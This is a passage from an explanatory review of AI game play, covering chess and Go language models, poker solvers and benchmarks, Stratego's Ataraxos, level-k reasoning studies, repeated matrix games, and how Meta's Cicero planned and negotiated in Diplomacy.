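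The system still had to learn to choose moves and explain them. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze 15,000 positions for about $650, and kept about 8,600 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. Training on these analyses produced a first version rated 1782.

The rest of the improvement came from seven rounds of search. In each round, the current version analyzed several hundred thousand positions, proposed three promising moves in each, and analyzed the positions those moves led to. A second language model merged the three analyses into one for the original position, explaining why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. The researchers checked the merged analysis with Stockfish and discarded it if its recommended line was worse than the system's first attempt. They then trained the system to write the remaining merged analyses directly from the original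 positions.

A position is worth as much as the best position its owner can reach from it. The system looked one move ahead and learned the result, so it could judge better the next time without looking ahead. In the next round, it looked one move ahead again with its improved judgment, so the effects of deeper search accumulated. Its rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating is based on 32 games, so the dip in the fifth round may be noise, but the total gain of 915 points is too large to be noise.

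Researchers distinguish external search, in which a separate program explores moves and consults the model, from internal search, in which the model works through lines of play in its own text. Google DeepMind compared the two in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025) and found that both improved a chess-trained model's play. QUEEN combines them differently, using an external procedure during training and then playing from a single written analysis.

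QUEEN is good evidence for the search view. Game-specific training put a small model about 500 rating points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 626 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied its initial training material. QUEEN is much weaker evidence that language models can learn to plan by themselves. Without Leela, the first version was rated 514, the same as a model that lost all 32 of its games, and skipping the board questions had the same effect. Leela alone plays better than QUEEN, so some chess skill is lost when it is put into words.

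QUEEN does more than repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five reasonable moves, it chose a different move 54% of the time. QUEEN also improved when the researchers trained it on text generated from Stockfish's evaluations instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses, and its first version started higher, at 2115. QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol judged both QUEEN's explanations and its own, giving QUEEN 2.8 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and itself 3.6.

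### Why Go is harder from text

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, estimate that a game of Go lasts about 150 turns with about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 80 turns and 35 moves per turn in chess, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^124 of chess. They also note that millions of Go games are available as lists of moves, but few come with written explanations that a language model could learn to reason from.

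The notation is another obstacle. In the format that Ma and colleagues use, X-Q16 records only that Black placed a stone at Q16. If the move captures five stones, the model has to work this out and remove them from its picture of the board. A chess record marks captures and identifies the piece that moved. Go stones also differ only in color, and whether one is safe depends on the empty points around its whole group, which may stretch across the board.

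Ma and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions from full-size Go games and counted a move as correct if it was among the candidates of KataGo, a leading Go program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34%, the best of the general-purpose models, while a network that imitates an 18-kyu beginner, near the bottom of the amateur scale, scored 67%. The general-purpose models date from early 2025 or before.

More recent models still struggle with problems confined to a small part of the board. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma et al., 2026) tests models on life-and-death problems, in which a player must save or capture a group in one area. The easiest problems suit players of 11 to 15 kyu and take about three moves to solve. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of these when it could choose the first move from four options, but only 19% of the hard problems when it had no list of options. Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model on the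 easiest problems, solved 52% and 4% under the same two conditions.

Bai and colleagues also turned the models' written reasoning into trees of moves and replies to see how they searched. Their efficiency score gives equal weight to how little effort a model spends on wrong first moves and how early it considers the right one. Stronger models found the right move sooner and stayed with it. But most models searched more like a program that explores moves without guidance than like KataGo, which uses a trained network to choose which moves to explore. Longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search. For closed models such as Gemini, the researchers could analyze only the reasoning summaries that companies release, so the search results are more reliable for open models.

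As with QUEEN, training on the game improves play. Ma and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 10 million Go positions that KataGo had analyzed, mixed with worked problems in mathematics and programming. They then rewarded the models for choosing KataGo's preferred moves and estimating the chance of winning accurately. The smaller version of LoGos, the resulting system, chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88% of the time. In full games, the researchers tested LoGos against networks that imitate players up to 9 dan, the top rank, and against a program with the strength of a mid-level professional. They place LoGos at professional level, based on games against programs rather than people.

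LoGos also kept its general abilities, and its smaller version did better at mathematics than a reasoning model of the same size. This makes it a stronger example than QUEEN of a general-purpose model that learned a game, although it too depended on an engine's evaluations of millions of positions.

A model that plays good moves still may not understand the board in the way its words imply. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a further-trained version of LoGos on Go terms such as atari, which describes a group with only one empty point left beside it. When the researchers changed nearby stones so that a term started or stopped applying, the model did not reliably change its answer. It was also less accurate with larger groups, where one stone far from the point in question can determine whether the whole group is about to be captured.

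## Poker and other games with hidden information

Poker often has no single best move, because the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet in the same way. Most research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each receive two private cards and share five more that the dealer turns up in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. A player wins if the opponent folds or by having the better hand at the end.

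### How often to bluff

Suppose all the cards are out and the pot holds 100 chips. One player bets 100, either with a strong hand that will win if the opponent calls, or as a bluff with a weak hand that will lose. If the opponent calls with probability c, the bluff wins 100 with probability 1 − c and loses 100 with probability c. Its average profit is

100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c

The bluff breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. If the opponent calls less often, the player can profit by bluffing with every weak hand.

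The opponent, meanwhile, pays 100 for a chance to win 200, which is the pot plus the bet. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, calling earns an average of

200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100

This is zero when b is one third, so the player should make one bluff for every two bets with strong hands. If the player never bluffs, an opponent who notices can fold to every bet, and strong hands then win only the 100 chips already in the pot. If the player bluffs at the right rate and the opponent calls half the time, strong hands win an average of 150 chips.

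The size of a bet affects how often the opponent should call and what share of bets should be bluffs. For a bet of 50 into a pot of 100, the opponent should call two thirds of the time, and a quarter of the bets should be bluffs. The calculation is harder before the last card, because weak hands can improve.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is the standard way to compute these frequencies for a whole game. It keeps regret totals, as described earlier for Rock-Paper-Scissors, for every decision point. A decision point covers all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, so it is defined by the player's own cards and the betting so far, whatever the opponent holds.

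1. The program starts with an arbitrary strategy for both players.
2. At each decision point, it works out what every action would earn if both players then followed their current strategies. It averages over the opponent's possible hands, giving more weight to hands with which the opponent would have bet this way. It ignores how likely the player's own strategy was to reach this point, which is the counterfactual part.
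3. It adds each action's gain over the current strategy to that action's regret total, and updates the probabilities as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.
4. It repeats the process many times and keeps the average strategy.

In the example above, suppose the program never bluffs and the opponent calls 30% of the time. A bluff would earn 70 − 30 = 40 chips on average and giving up earns nothing, so the regret for bluffing rises by 40, before weighting. The program starts to bluff, which makes calling profitable, so the regret for calling rises too. The players' average strategies approach one bluff in every three bets and one call for every two bets faced.

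Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017) that they had essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. No-limit hold'em is far too large for such a solution. Its tree of possible play has more than 10^164 points, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). In 2015, an early no-limit program called Claudico finished more than $700,000 behind four professionals after 80,000 hands, according to the magazine Card Player.

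Libratus, which followed in 2017, combined CFR with search to handle the size of the game. It first ran CFR on a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only some bet sizes. Then, in the later rounds of each hand it played, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. The computation took more than 15 million processor-core hours. Fortune (2017) reported that Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and finished more than $1.7 million in chips ahead. Players compare results in big blinds, a unit equal to the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. The big blind was $100, so Libratus won about 14 big blinds per 100 hands.

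Pluribus extended the method to six players in 2019. It also began with a strategy from CFR, then looked a few moves ahead during play. Its search let every player choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand, whereas ordinary search assumes a fixed opponent. Pluribus computed what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its actual hand.

### General-purpose models against each other

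Google DeepMind and Kaggle held a heads-up no-limit hold'em event in Game Arena from 2 to 4 February 2026. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard entered a knockout tournament, with the semifinals on the second day and the final on the third. The organizers released the full leaderboard, led by GPT-5.2, alongside the final. Kelly's announcement omits the number of hands played and how the organizers controlled for luck.

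OpenAI's models led several other contests. In 2025, o3 won PokerBattle.ai, a five-day game among nine models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. MOVE 37's *The Better Angels of Our Machines* describes a small hobby arena where GPT-5.5 won the poker title in June 2026. Because the formats and harnesses differed, these results are more convincing together than any one is alone, but a model can beat other language models at poker without playing it well.

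### Against a near-equilibrium program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models against GTO Wizard AI, a specialized system that plays close to an equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. The researchers corrected the results for luck using the AIVAT method. When a card is dealt, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the new position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the result. It does the same for GTO Wizard AI's random choices. The corrections average to zero, so they reduce noise without favoring either player.

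These are some of the results, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Player | Actual result | Corrected for luck | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high effort) | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high effort) | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 (high effort) | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
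| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from a much stronger player over 5,000 hands through luck. Grok 4 did about as well as it would have by folding every hand.

For scale, Provost and colleagues estimate that a strong professional usually wins around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, though against human opponents. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, is a more direct comparison. It lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, about the same rate as the best general-purpose models of early 2026. In April and May 2026, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 per 100, with a standard error of 2.5. That is slightly better than GPT-5.3, but the difference could be chance. All of these language models are older than the leaders of the November 2026 chess list.

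The test is also lenient because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. Players lose by taking actions that an equilibrium strategy would never take, but not by taking reasonable actions at the wrong frequency. In the example with a pot of 100, an opponent who keeps calling half the time makes every bluff break even, so a player could bluff with all weak hands or none of them and lose nothing. A professional who noticed would start calling every bet if the player always bluffed with weak hands, and folding to every bet if the player never did.

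A match against adaptive human experts would therefore be a harder test in some respects, but no long match between a general-purpose model and professionals seems to have been published. Provost and colleagues explain that such matches are expensive and can take weeks to give a statistically significant result. Professionals took part in the Game Arena event only as commentators.

### How many hands a comparison needs

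The standard errors in the table let us estimate how many hands are needed to tell two models apart. For the better models, the error after 5,000 corrected hands is about 3.5 big blinds per 100 hands. Suppose two models differ by 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and we want that difference to be at least two standard errors. The error of a difference between two independent results is √2 times the error of each, so each model's error must be no more than 5/(2√2), or about 1.8. That is about half the current error, and halving an error takes four times as many hands, so each model must play about 20,000.

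The estimate of 20,000 hands per model assumes the AIVAT correction. Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands, so without it each model would need about 200,000. Smaller differences need far more hands, and confirming the gap of 1.8 between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 would take about 150,000 corrected hands per model. Running GPT-5.4 for 5,000 hands cost $1,915, so even the 20,000-hand comparison would cost about $7,700 for that model alone.

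Few contests between models come close. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that the models in PokerBattle.ai played nearly 4,000 hands each. In the hobby arena, a player that moved at random was briefly ahead of models from three leading companies in the overall ratings, which covered 17 games.

### Recurring errors

The simplest error is misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 mistook the suits of its hand about 2% of the time. For example, it treated a queen of diamonds and a nine of spades as the same suit, which made a flush seem more likely than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three fours, one in its hand and two on the board, but described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. Such an error can affect every later decision in the hand. Provost and colleagues think these errors explain some but not all of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI.

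Models also choose bad bet sizes. Li and colleagues report that models with ordinary prompts often bet medium-strength hands into large pots, where worse hands will fold and better ones will call. The models also pick sizes that don't fit any sensible mix of strong hands and bluffs.

Predictable betting is a deeper problem. When its opponent opened the betting, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best starting hands and called with nearly all the others, so an observant opponent could fold to every such raise unless it had a strong hand. Provost and colleagues found that models seem to look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering the other hands they might have played the same way. But the correct bluffing frequency depends on that whole set of hands. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), a model can therefore give fluent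 and accurate poker commentary while missing the frequencies that equilibrium play requires.

A model's action sometimes contradicts its reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini graded samples of reasoning from five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In limit hold'em, the models scored between 1.60 and 1.88 for acting as they had reasoned, and between 0.30 and 1.65 for getting the facts right. Factual errors were therefore the bigger problem, at least among these older models and with only 20 samples from each.

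Li and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is choosing which piece of poker knowledge to apply. Their harness, PokerSkill, does much of this for the model. Ordinary code classifies the hand, the board and the betting so far, looks up advice that expert players wrote for that situation, and rules out unreasonable actions. With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0. Playing by PokerSkill's rules without a model also lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

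This is good evidence for the harness view, since the models did not change. PokerSkill never consults a solver during play, but its experts learned from solvers, and its advice for the first betting round includes tables of how often to play each hand. Some of the missing frequencies therefore came from equilibrium research.

### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

Poker has less hidden information than some other games. A hold'em opponent can have any of 1,326 hands, and a program can keep a probability for each. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks stay hidden until they meet an enemy piece in battle. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so the methods used for poker don't scale to Stratego.

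*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a specialized system for Stratego. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

Ataraxos trained on 163 million games of self-play, with one network learning to arrange the pieces and another to move them. To keep the strategies from cycling, the researchers began with large updates and a strong pull toward random play, then reduced both during training. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

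They then trained a separate belief network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, using the true positions from self-play as the correct answers. The network predicts the pieces one square at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. For example, if it has already placed the opponent's only marshal, it will predict a different piece for the next square.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements. It tries candidate moves against them, plays up to 40 moves ahead and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probability of moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.3 seconds a move against Niemeijer.

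A general-purpose model playing from text has no separate steps for listing the opponent's possible hands with their probabilities, testing each action against them, or drawing its action from a calculated mix. Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that it may have good estimates of hidden facts and still fail to act on them.

Dai and colleagues tried to bring a model's play closer to equilibrium by training it on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then with rewards based on a CFR solver. Its explanations improved, but its play was still not competitive. Training a model to query a solver for the equilibrium action and the odds produced much better play, which supports the search view.

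Solvers and self-play both need an exact model of the game. Ataraxos trained on a simulator that can update millions of Stratego positions per second, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Games such as Werewolf, where players hide their roles in conversation, are much harder to simulate this way.

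## How deeply models reason about other players

An equilibrium strategy in two-player poker is safe against any opponent, so a player can do well without predicting what a particular opponent will do. In many other games, the best choice depends on how far the other players think ahead. Economists study this with the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from a 1936 passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition that readers won by picking the faces other readers would find prettiest (quoted in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, 2014).

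### Why 0 usually loses

A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, and should name two-thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects the others to name 33 should name 22, and one who expects 22 should name 15. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the number by two-thirds, so the numbers shrink toward 0, the game's only equilibrium.

People don't reason all the way to 0. Their first guesses cluster near 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Suppose ten people average 37 and an eleventh player names 0. The overall average is 370/11, or about 33.6, and the target is two-thirds of that, or about 22.4. Any guess from 1 to 44 is closer to the target than 0 is.

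### Estimating depth from choices

In the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the beauty contest, a level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes instead that players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, with a mean called τ (tau). If τ is 1.5, a player at level 2 expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects their average to be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names two-thirds of that, about 27, instead of 22.

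Solving the level-k formula for k converts a single guess into a depth of reasoning. A guess of 20, for example, gives log(20/50)/log(2/3), or about 2.3. Averaging a group's guesses can mislead. If half the players guess 33 and half guess 22, the average corresponds to a depth of about 1.5, even though half the players are at level 1 and half are at level 2. Researchers therefore assume that each guess is some level's number plus random error, and look for the mixture of levels, or the value of τ, that makes the observed guesses most probable.

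In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024, revised October 2025), Kader and Lee estimated τ from 100 independent answers per model and condition. They took the human data from earlier experiments.

| Target and number of players | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the average, 11 players | 4.42 | 4.00 | 2.39 | 0.00 |
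| Two-thirds of the average, 2 players | 7.09 | 2.33 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Half the average, 11 players | 2.52 | 2.83 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Four-thirds of the average, 11 players | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The human figures are rough, with a 95% range of 0 to 1.09 in the standard game, and depth varies between groups of people. On a different measure, *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) reports a depth of 0.87 for laboratory subjects, 1.91 for newspaper readers and 2.63 for game theorists. GPT-4 scored 0.25 with an ordinary prompt and 1.89 with a prompt that led it through the levels of reasoning.

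Deeper reasoning is not always better. Against a large group of people whose guesses average 37, the winning number is about 25, which is less than two levels deep. A level-4 player names 10 and probably loses. In the two-player game, however, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice against anyone. The high depth estimate for o1 in that game shows that it usually solved the problem, but not that it predicted its opponent.

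### Do models adjust to the opponent they are told about?

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the standard game in 4,200 trials. The prompts described the other players as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Twenty-one models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, guessed lower numbers against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Most of the other seven were older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which guessed 50 regardless of the prompt.

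Most of the newer models therefore did not assume that everyone is fully rational. Their guess of 20 is only a little low against people. Teo cites another study in which leading models guessed about 18, and describes this as far short of the human guess of 37. That criticism is fair if a model is supposed to imitate people, but a model trying to win should guess about 25, which makes 18 too low by 7 rather than 19.

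Kim interprets the adjustment as self-awareness, but a model could make it just by assuming that AI is good at well-known puzzles. That assumption is sometimes wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both named 50. In a large group of such models, a player who named 0 would lose to all of them.

### Predicting an actual opponent

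A prompt that mentions "humans" lets a model use what it has read about experiments. Predicting particular people from their past play is a different task. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. It gave models the earlier rounds of real beauty contests, asked for the next number, and scored the answer against what the human players did. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, winning 17% of sessions. That result is hard to judge without knowing the group sizes, since an average player in a group of ten wins 10% of the time.

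GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% of sessions and GPT-5.4 won 8%, although both answered about 95% of International Economics Olympiad questions correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. With 1,000 test cases, a gap of seven points in win rate is unlikely to be chance. Knowing more economics did not make these models better at predicting players. Claude Opus 5 did well at both, however, winning 16% of sessions and answering 95% of the questions correctly.

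Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, separated the two tasks more cleanly. They first made sure that every depth of reasoning up to at least nine led to a different choice. In many games, some depths lead to the same choice. When two players divide a set of items, for example, a level-1 player claims whatever a level-0 player leaves, so a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, players request between 50 and 70 points and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if they request exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on.

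Four models played against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's depth. In the other, the models saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Game | Depth described | Depth inferred from moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
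| Auction in which both bidders pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of a fixed total | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game, usually because it stopped one level short, although the individual replies it calculated were correct. When the prompt gave only past moves, models often reasoned several steps too far against a level-0 opponent, even when they had correctly identified it as level-0.

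The scoring may make inferring depth look harder than it is. The past moves included random errors, and the best reply to an opponent who makes errors can differ from the best reply to the intended move. Some sensible choices may therefore have counted as wrong, though probably not enough to explain a score of 1–3%.

In simpler games, at least one model has predicted opponents better than people do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and 184 people play Rock-Paper-Scissors against programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds each. The models saw the letters J, Q and Z instead of the names of the moves. GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs, and did better as the programs' reasoning level rose, while people did worse. But people had at most three seconds per move, whereas GPT-5 had the history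 written out and could reason before it answered. The result shows that GPT-5 can track an adaptive opponent, but is weaker evidence of how it compares with people who have time to think.

### Self-interest and coordination

Researchers also use matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. In battle of the sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Each might get 3 points for attending their own favorite together, 2 for attending the other's favorite together, and 0 for going alone. People who play this repeatedly often take turns, and average 2.5 points each. A player who always chooses their own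 favorite while the partner alternates averages only 1.5.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games but poorly when they had to coordinate. In the 2023 preprint, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 types of game, ten rounds at a time. If a partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Against such a partner, constant defection earns more points. With the payoffs above, it earns 46 over ten rounds, while defecting in the first round and then cooperating earns 28. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again in the third round.

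In battle of the sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options. It probably did better in the prisoner's dilemma because a selfish player there doesn't need to predict the other player's move, whereas in battle of the sexes the best choice depends on the partner's. GPT-4 could predict the alternation but didn't act on it. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before each choice, a method Payne later used in simulated nuclear crises.

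The same kind of prompt seems to have helped two other models partly by making them less predictable, so the improvement may not always come from better predictions. Sohail and colleagues tested it in a game where an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's model shirked in almost every round, which the employer could easily exploit. Asking it to predict the employer's choice first raised its average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gained, although its predictions were worse than chance.

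Newer models have made progress on both problems. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly in repeated battle of the sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to coordinate. Sobotka and colleagues found that in 8.5% of games with two actions per player, GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs. The figure rose to 28.1% with three actions per player, so the gap between belief and action returned in slightly more complex games.

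### One-sentence messages

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Such messages can hold an alliance together in Diplomacy, but their effect is easier to isolate in a matrix game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round matches between copies of four small open-weight models. The matches covered four games, each presented in six settings such as business or international relations. In half of the matches, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round.

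Players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Without messages, two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, switched almost every round, even in a game where one action was best whatever the partner did. Messages also made both players more likely to settle on the cooperative action and raised average payoffs in all four games.

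This does not show that the models understood each other's promises, because stating a plan might steady a model's own next choice as well as inform its partner. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play less steady. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the leading models may behave differently.

Some agent developers build explicit structure around the model rather than leave such decisions to it alone. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that the top systems repeatedly relied on such structure in a 2025 competition that included a three-player prisoner's dilemma with messages.

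### Are the answers in the training data?

Many of these games appear in textbooks, so a model may remember the right choice without working it out. Akata and colleagues called the actions F and J, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving when they changed the labels, the order of the options and the currency. Such changes are a weak test for memorization because a model can still recognize a game from its payoffs, just as models recognized disguised tic-tac-toe from its rules.

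Changing the payoffs is a stricter test. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) doubled the stakes when Paper beats Rock, which makes the equilibrium 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors. The model responded much as it had to ordinary Rock, Paper, Scissors.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the names and filled the payoff tables with random numbers. Qwen3.5-9B did well on textbook games but came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of random games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Harder arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff solved 72% of the two-action games. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its score from 34% to 10%. Training on small random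 games raised success on the five-action games to 61%, so the model could learn a method that carried over to larger tables.

Kader and Lee suspect that memorization also explains why models did so badly when the target was four-thirds of the average. The equilibrium is then 100, and players have to reason toward higher numbers instead of lower ones, which is rare in published research. But people also showed little depth here, so the models' low scores are not clear evidence of memorization.

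Zhang and Sarkar's ring game gives the best evidence that newer models can calculate. Five players in a ring choose numbers up to 20, with a bonus for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbor and a smaller one for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbor. The correct choices for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model that only subtracts 3 goes wrong at level 4. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, three of the four models chose correctly 71% to 87% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one level 98% of the time. This counts against a simple version of the pattern view, though for the deeper opponents the prompt stated the level, which is a strong hint about how to solve the problem.

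## Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

In the matrix games, a one-sentence message each round made two models' play steadier. Diplomacy adds private conversations and alliances that can last for many turns, though only one player can win outright.

### Why players need allies

Each power starts with three supply centers, except Russia, which starts with four. The other 12 of the 34 centers start unowned. The first player to hold 18 centers wins. A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, players add or remove armies and fleets to match the number of centers they hold, so early gains make later ones easier.

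All units are equally strong, and there are no dice. A unit attacks or defends with a strength of one, plus one for each nearby unit that supports it, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defense. In an example adapted from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a German fleet tries to enter Sweden, where Russia has a single fleet. Alone, the German fleet fails because the two sides are equally strong. If England's fleet in Norway supports it, the attack succeeds by two to one.

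England can promise this support and then order something else, and Germany will find out only when everyone reveals their orders. Germany can also betray England by attacking Norway instead, and if Russia secretly agrees to help from St. Petersburg, the German fleet can drive the English fleet out. The rules don't enforce promises, but a player who breaks one will soon need support again, perhaps from the same people.

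### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's Cicero used a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters, and a separate planning program chose the moves. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the system on games from the website webDiplomacy, including about 40,000 games with 12.9 million messages between players.

Cicero begins by predicting what people would do. A network trained to imitate human players takes in the board and the conversation so far, and gives a probability for each set of orders that a player might submit. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the network can learn false connections between what people write and how they move. The planner therefore adjusts each probability according to how much the orders would benefit the player:

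new probability ∝ human probability × e^(value/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction stays to human play. Suppose Russia has promised to support an ally's attack, and the imitation network gives an 80% chance that it will do so and a 20% chance that it will attack the ally instead. Suppose betraying the ally is worth 0.1 more to Russia than keeping the promise. If λ is 0.1, the odds of betrayal rise by a factor of e (about 2.7), and its probability rises from 20% to about 40%. The probability is about 22% if λ is 1, and about 88% if λ is 0.03.

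The value of an order depends on what the other players do, so the planner repeats this calculation for the players many times and averages the results. It has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. A promise raises the predicted probability that a player will do what they promised, and a strong reason to break the promise lowers it. Because conversations are private, the planner must also account for what each player doesn't know. If Cicero and an ally are plotting against Turkey, the planner must predict Turkey's orders without assuming that Turkey knows about the plot.

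Cicero then chooses the orders with the highest expected value for itself, giving much less weight to matching human play. Its value estimates come from self-play in which the same planning method kept every player close to human behavior. This avoided DORA's problem with private conventions.

Cicero then turns the plan into messages by giving its language model a set of orders for itself and for the player it is writing to. Its own orders are the ones it currently plans to submit. For the other player, it picks whichever orders would help Cicero most among those that seem reasonably likely, so it tends to ask for favors the other player might grant. It recalculates the plan every time it sends or receives a message. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version given neither the plan nor the board.

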